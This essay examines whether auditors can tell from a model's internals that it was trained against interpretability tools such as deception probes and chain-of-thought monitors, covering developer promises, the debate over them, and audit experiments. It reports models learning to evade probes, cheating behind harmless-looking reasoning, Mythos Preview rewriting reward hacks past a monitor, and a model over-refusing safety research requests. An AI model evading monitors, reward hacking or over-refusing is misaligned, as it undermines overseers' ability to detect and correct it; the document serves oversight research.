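# Detecting from a model's internals whether it was trained against interpretability tools

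## Probes, training against them, and what developers promise

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. Researchers hope to use it for safety. For example, a detector that reads deception from a language model's internal states might catch a lie that looks fine in the text. The detector is much less useful if the developer used it during training, because the model may have learned to lie without triggering it. Some AI developers therefore say that they do not train their models against these tools. Few researchers have directly studied whether an auditor can check such a statement from the finished model alone, so much of the evidence comes from related problems.

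### Activations and probes

A language model is a stack of layers. Training sets its weights, the numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. When the model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In large models, each list has thousands of entries. Activations change with the input, and anyone who has the weights can record them.

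A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to work on language structure, most of it between 2016 and 2019, which asked whether a classifier could recover things like syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations. The recipe for deception is the same. A researcher collects honest and deceptive texts, records the activations *h* for each, and fits a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score

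z = w·h + b

comes out high for deceptive texts and low for honest ones. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results, which is why this is a *linear* probe. A threshold turns the score into a verdict.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the fit gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Six statements might then score as follows:

| Statement | Truth | Activations h | Score z |
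|---|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| B | deceptive | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.0 |
| C | deceptive | (1.0, 1.5) | −0.5 |
| D | honest | (1.2, 1.0) | 0.4 |
| E | honest | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.0 |
| F | honest | (0.0, 0.5) | −1.5 |

With the threshold at zero, the probe catches A and B, misses C, and raises a false alarm on D. A different threshold would give different errors, so researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Here, A and B each score higher than all three honest statements, while C scores higher than E and F but lower than D. The deceptive statement therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, an AUROC of about 0.89.

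Simple probes trained on little data can work well. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), a linear probe on a model's activations during reasoning predicted whether the final response would be aligned, and did so more accurately than human readers or GPT-4.1 reading the reasoning text. As few as 100 training examples were enough for strong results. However, a property's presence in the activations does not show that the model uses it, and a "deception" probe may be detecting a topic or tone that happened to accompany deception in its training examples.

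### How a probe gets into training

Training against a probe means letting its score influence what the model learns. The most direct way is to add the score to the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

L = L_task + λz

where λ sets how much the score counts. Training works by computing how the loss changes with each weight of the model, and part of that calculation now runs through the probe. The update therefore contains exact directions for moving the activations out of the probe's way. Statement A could shift from (2.0, 0.5) to (1.0, 2.0), which takes its score from 2.5 to −1.0, while the model outputs the same lie as before. It would only need to keep the relevant information somewhere the probe gives no weight, and with thousands of activations there is plenty of room. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes this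 as giving the model "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an answer, a grader assigns it a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A developer can subtract the probe's score from that reward. The standard algorithms, called policy gradient methods, then follow

E[R · ∇ log π(y|x)], with R = R_task − λz

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes answer *y* to prompt *x*. The score only scales the update up or down, and no derivative passes through the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a literature review, takes an important consequence from work by Taufeeque and colleagues: this kind of training puts no direct pressure on the model to write the same text with different activations. The pressure is indirect. Answers that leave the probe quiet become more common, and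 an answer can do that by being honest or by wording the lie in a way the probe misses.

It's not obvious that this makes rewards safer than gradients through a probe. Nanda finds rewards less concerning. A commenter on his post guessed that they are more concerning, because evasion learned through rewards may carry over to other probes, while gradients through one probe will mostly just break that probe.

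A probe can also rank answers for preference training, in which the developer shows the model pairs of answers with one marked as better. The developer could mark whichever answer has the lower deception score. Of answers C and D in the table, the lie scores −0.5 and the honest statement scores 0.4, so the model would learn to prefer the lie. If both answers were lies, it would learn to prefer the one better hidden from the probe.

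Filtering can leave lies in the training data, though it looks like the most harmless method. The developer runs the probe over a body of text, discards whatever it flags, and trains on the rest. With the threshold at zero, the developer discards A, B and D. One of the three remaining statements is a lie of a kind this probe can't detect. A single pass probably applies little pressure, but the pressure adds up over repeated passes. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection, because interpretability tools remove the misbehavior they catch, further training for capabilities produces new misbehavior, and after many rounds only the misbehavior the tools miss remains.

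All four routes are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Deception and a high score go together in the model on which the researcher fitted the probe. Training against the probe penalizes only the score, which the model can lower by ceasing to deceive or by deceiving in a way the probe doesn't detect. Which it does depends on which change is easier for training to find, so we can't predict the outcome from Goodhart's law alone.

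In the best-known demonstration, OpenAI trained a model using a reward that depended partly on a monitor reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes the results at length in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. After a little of this training, the agent was more capable and cheated no more than the baseline. After more training, it learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking reasoning. Experiments with probes have had more mixed results, with models becoming honest in some settings and evading the probe in others.

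### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made the clearest public statement about activations. In April 2026 it published *Alignment Risk Update*, a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to a limited set of customers. The assessment includes this sentence: "We do not train against any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring". A *compliance claim* is a statement of this kind, that a given model was not trained against given interpretability tools.

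Anthropic named two exceptions, both concerning reasoning text. Some of the data for supervised fine-tuning (training on example transcripts) came from earlier models and had passed through filters with access to the chain of thought. A technical error also let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8 percent of RL episodes, a share Anthropic later revised to at least 5.1 percent. Anthropic stated no exception to its claim about activations.

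It makes sense that one sentence covers both reasoning and activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that RL affects a model's reasoning much as it affects its activations, because the developer grades only the final answer and the earlier steps change only insofar as they help produce it. Both may therefore still contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. Training directly on either one would risk teaching the model to keep such things out of it as well.

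Anthropic wants to avoid what it calls "Goodharting", a form of overfitting in which a model learns to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way, so the result no longer reflects its behavior elsewhere. The company also relies on its restraint when it interprets other evidence. In one test, staff had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks (cases where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task) to get them past the monitor that watches RL training. With a single attempt, none of the tested hacks fell below the level at which the monitor would report a severe issue. With up to ten rounds of five parallel rewrites, and with the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds, about 40 percent did. Anthropic considered the second setup unrealistically adversarial because, it says, it does not train against this monitor, so the 40 percent would matter much more if that were untrue.

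Anthropic compares its safeguard to the usual division of data in machine learning. Practitioners fit a model on a training set, tune their choices on a validation set, and keep a test set untouched so the final measurement is unbiased. Anthropic's equivalent of the test set is an "outer layer" of oversight, which consists of monitoring during training, alignment audits, and monitoring of the deployed model. When this oversight reveals a problem, staff build a small fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use that as the validation set. They train the fix on data from a third source.

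For example, the model had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced the refusals to imbalanced stylistic features in existing datasets and corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. They did not try to fix another known issue, whistleblowing, because they had not done the analysis needed for a principled fix.

Information from the test set in this scheme does leak into training. Anthropic uses its findings to decide which problems to fix, and acknowledges that they "inform our training process indirectly". Mowshowitz counts any such use as pressure on the detector. He quotes a fable by the researcher known as Davidad in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that no gradient can enter, and Toad replies, "But there is still selection pressure". OpenAI acknowledged the same problem with patching flaws that its reasoning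 monitor had found, but called the likely effect very slight and said it had no empirical evidence of it so far. An auditor checking whether Anthropic trains on its detectors has to know which standard to apply, because Anthropic does so a little by Mowshowitz's standard but not by its own.

Comparable statements about activations are hard to find. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk", so the concern predates Mythos Preview. The company's next report, from August, revisits the part of the promise about reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes passages from it in which Anthropic revises its estimates of how often graders saw the chain of thought in several models and admits that it had repeatedly been wrong to believe it had closed almost all the leaks.

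In 2025, OpenAI publicly advised against putting strong optimization pressure on chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* credits OpenAI with apparently having followed this advice. The advice concerns reasoning text, so it gives an auditor nothing to check about probes.

By contrast, at least one company, Goodfire, openly plans to use interpretability tools in training. Its *Intentional Design* sets out a program in which developers use these tools to predict what a model will learn from each piece of data, so that they can intervene in the training. In July 2026 the company announced a private beta of a training platform, Silico, and showed it reproducing a method that uses probes as rewards.

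### The dispute over the promise

Goodfire's plans set off much of the 2026 argument about whether anyone should make or keep such a promise. Mowshowitz states the case for a flat prohibition in terms of a model that produces an output X by some method M, which researchers analyze with a technique T. Developers may train on X but never on M or T, because they need T to find out whether the model is misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are merely harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The argument doesn't depend on evasion being the more likely outcome, because the probe would stop flagging unaligned thoughts in either case and the developer could no longer use it to tell which had happened.

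Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes this danger seriously but objects to treating it as settled. He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behavior. Researchers accept this when training on outputs but not on chains of thought, and he sees no fundamental reason to rule out training on internals before anyone has done the experiments. Some goals may also be much easier to specify using internals, such as getting the model to do the right thing for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching.

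He expects the technique to work best where the model has an acceptable alternative to beating the probe, because training tends to find the easiest solution. The probe has to be extremely robust if beating it is the only way to do well on the task, but if an honest solution exists, beating the probe only has to be harder than switching to that solution. He worries more about developers who refit the probe regularly during training, for instance every 100 steps, since that could push a model toward representations that no probe can read. With a frozen probe (fitted beforehand and never updated), he guesses that a new probe fitted afterward would work.

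One critic in the comments answered that internals differ from outputs because developers have nothing else to check if internals become unreliable. Developers who train on behavior can still look at the reasoning, and those who make the reasoning unreliable can still look at the activations. The critic also expects companies to use any profitable method until somebody proves that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that nonlinear probes might still work where linear ones fail. He also doubts that there is much of a test set to protect yet: "We don't have lie detectors that I trust."

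*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* takes a position close to Nanda's but gives a more definite rule. Developers may train on a proxy for alignment, including one computed from internals, provided that some measures uncorrelated with it remain available for validation. It is hard to establish that measures are uncorrelated, because two detectors can share blind spots or degrade together, and researchers are still working out how to measure either. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that developers instead keep the version of the model from before the interpretability training, run the evaluations on it, and publish it alongside the new one.

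Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, sides with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky on language models, though he is sometimes grouped with the defenders. He makes an exception for a brain-like design. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so human reward signals must somehow read the brain's model of the world. Byrnes thinks this mostly works because reward changes what a person wants, while a separate process updates the beliefs that the reward reads. Language models have no such separation, so his exception doesn't help a developer who wants to train a current model on a probe. Even in the brain-like case, he concedes that if the system happens on a deceptive plan that goes undetected, the reward will reinforce it.

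Nanda and a commenter also disagreed about how much engineering a breach would take, which affects how likely one is. Nanda thinks adding internals to a frontier developer's training system would be a "massive pain" and expects nobody to do it soon without a large payoff. The commenter estimated a few days of work at most. Either way, someone would have to add them deliberately. Reasoning text is in the same transcript as the answer, so a bug can expose it to a grader. Activations are usually discarded unless someone records them, so training on them by accident seems considerably less likely, though a filter built for another purpose could still cause it.

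Nanda ends by listing things he doesn't know, including whether a new probe will work on a model trained against a frozen one, whether such training also breaks other kinds of interpretability tools, and how much harder a probe is to beat when gradients don't pass through it. An auditor needs the same answers, because they determine what traces the training would leave in the model if a developer broke its promise.

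## Turning the claim into something a test can contradict

Anthropic's promise about Mythos Preview is clearer than most, but an auditor couldn't test it as written. Anthropic didn't say which activation monitors it meant, which properties they measure, or which stages of training it kept them out of. Without those details, almost any test result would be compatible with the promise.

### What the claim has to specify

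The claim should name the tools, because training against one probe may not affect another. An auditor can check whether a named deception probe works worse than it should, but if the developer says only that it used no interpretability tools, the auditor has to guess which detector would have been damaged if the claim were false. The claim should also name the properties those tools detect, since a probe for harmful requests might still work normally on a model that learned to evade a deception probe.

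The claim should also cover each stage of training. Anthropic writes that it doesn't directly train against its RL monitors, and that it uses the same monitoring tools to filter data for supervised fine-tuning. Both statements can be true if filtering doesn't count as direct training. Those monitors read transcripts, but a developer could also keep a probe out of the reward and use it as a filter.

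Indirect influence is harder to identify, especially when it comes through earlier models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. According to Anthropic, this line goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If an old model had learned to word its lies so that a probe missed them, later models could inherit the probe's influence in the same way, because the transcripts would contain that wording. If the old model had instead kept the same wording and changed only its activations, its transcripts would probably pass on much less.

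A claim also needs to specify a model and a date, because Anthropic's estimates of how much reasoning leaked into rewards changed over time and differ widely between models. The August figure that Mowshowitz quotes for Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.2 percent of RL episodes, far below the figure for Mythos Preview.

A developer that wanted to be tested could write something like this:

> No score from deception probes P1 to P4, or from any other classifier that reads activations, entered a loss, reward, preference label or data filter at any stage of training, from pretraining to the released weights with hash H. The same is true of every earlier model whose outputs we trained on. We ran P1 and P2 on three finished candidates and saw the scores before choosing one to release. This is what we knew on 1 December 2026.

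The hash is a short code computed from the weights, which the auditor can use to confirm that the claim is about the model they have. The sentence about the three candidates makes the claim more useful by disclosing some indirect influence, so the auditor knows not to treat P1 and P2 as untouched.

Even this version of the claim describes what the developer did, while a test on the finished model measures how the model turned out. Training with a probe penalty would break the promise even if its weight λ were tiny, but might leave nothing to find. A larger penalty would also break the promise, but it might have made the model honest instead of teaching it to hide anything. To test the claim, the auditor has to work out what measurements to expect if it is true.

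### The two hypotheses

A newspaper has a similar problem when it tries to prove that a language model was trained on its articles. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that "the model wasn't trained on this article" is too vague to test, because it covers every model that could have been trained on any data without the article. The paper suggests imagining that the developer collects the article along with the rest of the data, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training.

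For a probe, we can imagine a developer whose post-training plan (the plan for all training after pretraining) includes a probe signal, such as the term −λz in the reward. A coin flip decides whether to set λ to zero:

H₀: the developer ran the plan without the probe signal.

H₁: the developer ran the same plan with the probe signal.

The starting weights, data, other rewards and number of steps are the same in both cases. Removing a data filter also leaves more data to train on, so a fairer H₀ would replace the filter with random removal of the same number of documents.

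Suppose the auditor calls a model *f* suspicious when some measurement T(f) falls in a range S. The false positive rate is then

Pr[T(f) ∈ S | H₀]

where the probability runs over all the models that the plan could have produced without the probe signal. Estimating it properly takes clean controls, which are models given comparable training with no probe signal.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a test is checked on only one model. Suppose models that never saw a particular article have a loss of 0 on it half the time, by luck, and a loss of 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other unseen article is always 1. A test that treats a low loss as proof of training will wrongly flag half of these models, but someone who checks it on the other unseen articles will find no errors. An auditor who judges a deception probe by how other probes behave on the same model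 runs the same risk, because training that wasn't directed against interpretability tools may still disturb a deception probe more than, say, a sentence-length probe.

### Why the base model is the wrong comparison

Clean controls are expensive, and many developers publish the base model (the model as it was after pretraining), so it is tempting to compare against that instead. For any measurement T,

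T(final) − T(base) = [T(clean) − T(base)] + [T(final) − T(clean)]

Ordinary post-training accounts for T(clean) − T(base), and only T(final) − T(clean) is relevant to the claim. An auditor who has just the base and final models can measure only the sum of these differences, T(final) − T(base).

Ordinary post-training can change a model's internals a lot. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model. In all eight successors, the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, though nothing suggests that a probe was used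 to train any of them. An auditor who treated a rotation of ten degrees as a sign of evasion would have flagged all eight. Distillation also rotated 38 control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by comparable amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

The verdict can also depend on which property the auditor picks. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes for true statements fitted on the base model came within four percentage points of the accuracy of the chat model's own probes. But when they added the chat model's own refusal direction to its activations, it refused every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8 percent of them. An auditor using the base model for comparison could therefore clear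 the chat model after testing truthfulness but flag it after testing refusal.

This comparison can also hide a breach. When Tsatsos applied the base model's probe to the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.899 to 0.926. If the developer had also trained against the probe and pushed its AUROC back down to 0.900, an auditor comparing the result with the base model would see almost no change, but one comparing it with a clean control would see a loss of 0.026.

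A clean control also has to match the kind of post-training. Tsatsos found that activations had hardly moved in some models trained from these bases by RL alone, with cosine similarities to the base model of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction). The distilled models had similarities of 0.79 to 0.96.

### What each level of access allows

How close an auditor can get to the right comparison depends on what the developer shares. The levels of access in the rows below aren't strictly cumulative, since a developer could share its probes without sharing any checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

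| Access | What the auditor can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | Fit fresh probes and compare different kinds of detector on one model | A starting point, so the auditor can't tell what post-training changed |
| Base and final weights | Measure the total change and apply probes fitted on the base model | A way to separate a probe signal from the rest of post-training |
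| Intermediate checkpoints | Find the stage at which a detector got worse | Knowledge of what happened in that stage |
| The developer's own probes | Test the exact detectors that the claim names | Assurance that these are all the probes, in the versions the developer used |
| Training data and code | Look for a probe in the loss, rewards, labels and filters, and train clean controls | Proof that this data and code produced these weights |

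Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, describes how the problem in the top row affects people trying to show that one model is a copy of another. Without the suspected original, they have "no reference to diff against". Finlayson calls it an open question whether anyone can infer from open weights how a model was trained, and proposes a test that nobody had yet researched. The Muon optimizer evens out the singular values of each update (the amounts by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions), so unusually even singular values in the finished weights might reveal that the developer used Muon.

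The bottom row is less decisive than it looks, because a developer could hand over clean code unrelated to the released model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways for a trainer to convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. In one, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance. Another relies on models temporarily overfitting to their training data, which helps the verifier detect whether a given example was included. Neither would reveal whether the trainer had used a probe to select the data.

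### Why the weights can't settle the question

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. Repeated swaps can arrange a layer of thousands of neurons in an astronomical number of orders.

Some changes of this kind break probes. In many current language models, rotating the activations passed between layers by a matrix Q and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the model's text exactly the same. A frozen probe would then compute w·Qh instead of w·h and might do no better than guessing. A fresh probe could learn the weights Qw and work as well as before, because Qw·Qh = w·h. A frozen probe can therefore fail on a model that nobody trained against it, although training wouldn't produce such an exact rotation by accident.

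Different training histories can also lead to identical weights. Suppose one developer discards 5,000 documents because a probe flagged them, and another discards the same 5,000 because human reviewers flagged them. If everything else matches, including the random seeds and the hardware, the two models will be identical, although only one developer trained against a probe. The models will also be identical if one developer gets preference labels from a probe, the other gets them from a human grader, and the labels agree on every pair. A developer who uses a probe to choose among finished runs can likewise end up with the same weights as one who never used a probe, because the probe wasn't used during any of the runs.

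A probe in the loss is harder to imitate exactly, but a near match may be possible. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied developers who claim to have removed the influence of someone's data from a model. Each training step moves the weights by an average over a small batch of *b* examples:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (1/b) Σ ∇L(xᵢ)

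where η is the step size and ∇L(xᵢ) is the gradient for example xᵢ. Only the average matters, so a batch whose gradients for some weight are 1 and 3 moves that weight exactly as far as a batch whose gradients are 2 and 2. Thudi and colleagues looked for substitute batches that left out the contested example and gave nearly the same step, and they found them for standard models and datasets. They conclude that even a complete log of training can't formally prove that a data point was absent.

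A developer could perhaps find ordinary examples that imitate the gradient of λz in the same way, though this extrapolates from their result. The substitutes are only approximate, and they pass if the verifier tolerates small errors. Verifiers usually have to, because different hardware gives slightly different results, but a verifier who could tighten that tolerance would catch more of the substitutes.

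This kind of match is very unlikely to happen by chance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reports that several networks trained with the same architecture, optimizer and data consistently ended up with significantly different weights when only the random initialization and data sampling changed. The paper argues that someone trying to reproduce a model's weights by another route would already need to know the final weights.

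A forensic test takes the weights as input, so it must give the same result for two identical models, even if they were trained differently. Its result can therefore be evidence of how a developer trained a model, but can't prove it. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under H₁ divided by its probability under H₀, measures the strength of that evidence.

### When the evidence can still be strong

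Similarity between two models' weights can give a very large likelihood ratio in favor of shared ancestry. The directions of a model's weights change little during further training, while separately initialized models end up far apart, so two models with very similar weights almost certainly share an ancestor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from weights alone. Similar behavior is much weaker evidence because, as Finlayson warns, models trained on similar data can behave alike without any copying.

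An auditor looking for training against a probe needs a trace that is equally hard to explain any other way. Zhang and colleagues show how to create one by randomizing in advance. A publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article and later ranks all billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the article, its ranking is independent of the publisher's random choice. The chance that the true number lands in the top *k* is then at most *k* in a billion, which the publisher can work out without a clean control.

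The same idea might work for probes. An auditor could fit 1,000 deception probes on different random samples of data, pick one at random before training begins, and give the developer only that one. If the chosen probe had no influence on training, the chance that the finished model would evade it more than any of the other 999 is at most 1 in 1,000. This test could easily miss a breach, because the developer could train against its own probe, or the model could learn to evade the other 999 about as well as the chosen one. But neither problem would make a false accusation more likely.

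## Testing old, held-out and fresh probes

The most obvious test is to check whether probes still work on the finished model. If a developer trained the model to avoid triggering a deception probe, that probe should separate lies from honest answers less well than it did before that training, but a new probe trained on the finished model's activations may still work well.

### Running the comparison

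Suppose the auditor has the base and final weights and wants to test a claim about deception probes. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Collect honest and deceptive texts and divide them into fitting, validation and test sets.
2. Fit several probes on the base model's activations and keep them frozen. If the developer never had these probes, they are held-out probes. Add any probes that the developer hands over.
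3. Record the final model's activations on the test texts and score them with all the old probes, unchanged.
4. Fit fresh probes on the final model's activations, one at every layer, using the original fitting texts.
5. Do the same with a clean control, if one exists, and compare.

The auditor needs fresh probes at every layer because training may have moved the information to an unmonitored layer. The best score among dozens of layers will be partly luck, so the auditor should choose the layer using the validation set and report its result on the test set.

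Running the same texts through every model isolates the change in activations, but a model may process a lie it reads differently from a lie it tells. Letting each model write its own answers is closer to how a monitor would be used, but the test set then changes with the model, since a model that lies less produces fewer deceptive examples and probably less blatant ones.

The test texts should also come from the same source as the texts used to fit the probe. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful prompts classified 99.6 percent of examples correctly on data like its training data, but only 29.5 percent of the prompts in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, even though the model was unchanged. An auditor who fitted a probe on one collection and tested the final model on the other would find a large loss of accuracy that the model's training had not caused.

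Finally, a probe's score needs a baseline. One is the score of a probe trained on a network with random weights. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that such probes can extract a good deal of information. Another baseline is the score of a classifier that sees only which words occur in the text. If a fresh probe does no better than this classifier, its success may show only that the model's activations still encode the words.

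### What the patterns would suggest

If frozen probes fail while fresh ones work, the information is still there but the old probe weights no longer detect it, as would happen if the model had learned to evade a fixed probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes one run in which training penalized a model whenever a probe flagged its answers. The model never learned to reward hack, but the probe initially flagged about 60 percent of its answers, and training pushed the probe's scores down. Afterward the probe caught 48 percent of the reward hacks in a set collected from other models, compared with 89 percent before. So training against a probe can make it less effective even when the model hasn't learned the behavior the probe is meant to detect.

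However, ordinary fine-tuning produces the same pattern. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested updates that never involved a probe and found that fresh probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the AUROC that frozen probes had lost.

As in the randomized test with 1,000 probes, stronger evidence would be a probe from the developer's own collection that does clearly worse than held-out probes fitted in the same way. But the auditor needs the probe the developer actually used, and training against that probe may make others worse too. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers trained the model Qwen3-8B against one monitor or probe in a coding environment and found that others sometimes got worse.

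If every probe fails, including the fresh ones, training may have destroyed the information or put it in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case in which information was destroyed. The training objective pulled activations toward a reconstruction built from what a probe could recover from them. This removed whatever the probe had missed, and freshly fitted probes lost accuracy too. A partial loss is less alarming, because it can happen when no probe is involved in training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through RL on a coding reward, without a probe, and found that accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a frozen probe and to 0.792 for a refitted one.

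A fresh probe can also fail because of how the auditor fitted it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe fitted only on those trials may have learned either one. Jayabahu ran Llama-3.1-8B on the game under 14 system prompts and fitted a fresh truth probe for each prompt. On the rival trials these probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. At the widest gap, the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on held-out ally trials.

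The weights were identical throughout, so an auditor who looked only at the fresh probes could have wrongly concluded that the model had changed. An AUROC of 0.080 is also a clue, since a probe that far below 0.5 separates the trials well but ranks them in the wrong order. Fitting probes on ally and rival trials together avoids the ambiguity. For a Gemma-2-9B model that was rewarded in training for lying to rivals and did so every time, probes fitted on ally trials alone averaged 0.006, while probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

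If no probe fails, the developer may have kept its promise, or broken it without leaving detectable traces. AUROC can also miss a change in the scores, because it depends only on their order. If training lowered all six scores in the worked example from the first section by 3, the probe would no longer flag any statement, but its AUROC would still be 0.89. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* includes cases like this, in which a monitor still separated good behavior from bad but rated the bad behavior as less and less suspicious. The auditor should also report how many lies each old probe catches at its original threshold.

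### The toxicity experiment

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) ran something close to this audit on models whose training history they knew. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version rarely produced toxic replies. They had it respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset, averaged its activations over each response, and labeled the response with RoBERTa, a separate text classifier. Each probe was a linear classifier fitted on 500 responses at layer 20, where toxicity was easiest to detect.

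The first part of the experiment used preference training. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the least and most toxic responses to each prompt formed a training pair. In the first run, the RoBERTa classifier ranked the responses, so no probe had any influence. The second run used a single probe to rank them, and the third used the average score of ten probes.

In the second part, they fine-tuned the model directly on toxic comments. One run used plain fine-tuning, and the other two added a frozen probe's toxicity estimate to the loss. The run with ten probes rotated through them. They were imitating a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming toxic.

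After each run, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes they had used in training, two held-out probes and two fresh ones:

| Training | Source of the signal | Toxic responses | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out | AUROC, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Text classifier, no probe | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference | 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference | 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
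| Supervised | No probe | 38% | 0.974* | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised | 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised | 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

*Plain fine-tuning used no probes, so this is the score of the corresponding probes on a model that had never trained against them.

An auditor who took a fresh AUROC below 0.9 to mean that the developer trained against a probe would misjudge all three preference-trained models, flagging the only one that wasn't trained against a probe and clearing the two that were. With a cutoff of 0.95, the auditor would correctly flag the one-probe model but would still get the other two wrong. Comparing against a clean control wouldn't help either. The text-classifier run is a reasonable control for the other two, and relative to it, training on a probe's rankings *raised* fresh AUROC by 0.156 with one probe and 0.222 with ten.

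Reversing the rule, so that a high AUROC counts as suspicious, fails on the supervised models because the one trained without a probe signal falls between the other two. The fresh probes' AUROC was 0.958 without a probe signal, 0.973 with one probe and 0.957 with ten. Held-out probes put the supervised models in the order an auditor would expect. A cutoff of 0.95 classifies all three correctly, but the margins are tiny, and the same cutoff misclassifies two of the preference-trained models.

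The supervised runs faintly show the more telling pattern, in which probes used in training lose more than held-out ones. On the model fine-tuned without probes, the probe group that other runs trained against scored 0.017 higher than the held-out probes. After training against one probe, that probe scored 0.005 lower than the held-out ones, a relative loss of 0.022. With ten probes, the relative loss was only 0.002. Wehner and Fritz take the used probes' lower scores as a sign that the model partly learned to evade them. They also believe that fine-tuning mostly lowered the probes' scores for toxic and harmless responses together, which would explain why AUROC fell so little.

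### Why the innocent model looked worst

Wehner and Fritz were surprised by the preference results. They hypothesize that when a probe ranks the responses, the model has to use the features the probe reads to tell the preferred response from the rejected one, so training favors preserving those features. Ranking by a text classifier doesn't create this pressure. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, gradients pass through the probe and give the model a direct way to evade it.

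This may be right, but it is incomplete. In all three preference runs, the model trained only on pairs of texts, and the probe affected only which texts went into the pairs. Any benefit to the probe must therefore have come from the choice of texts. Perhaps a probe tends to pick pairs that differ in ways the model already represents clearly, while a text classifier picks up on other differences, but the experiment doesn't test this.

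Labeling errors could also explain a drop in AUROC in the no-probe run. Wehner and Fritz used the same RoBERTa classifier to rank the responses in that run and to decide which responses counted as toxic when they measured the probes. Training a model to score low on a classifier probably leaves more borderline cases and more cases the classifier gets wrong. A probe that judged the mislabeled responses correctly would then have a lower AUROC. An auditor could check this by having people, or a different classifier, label the responses.

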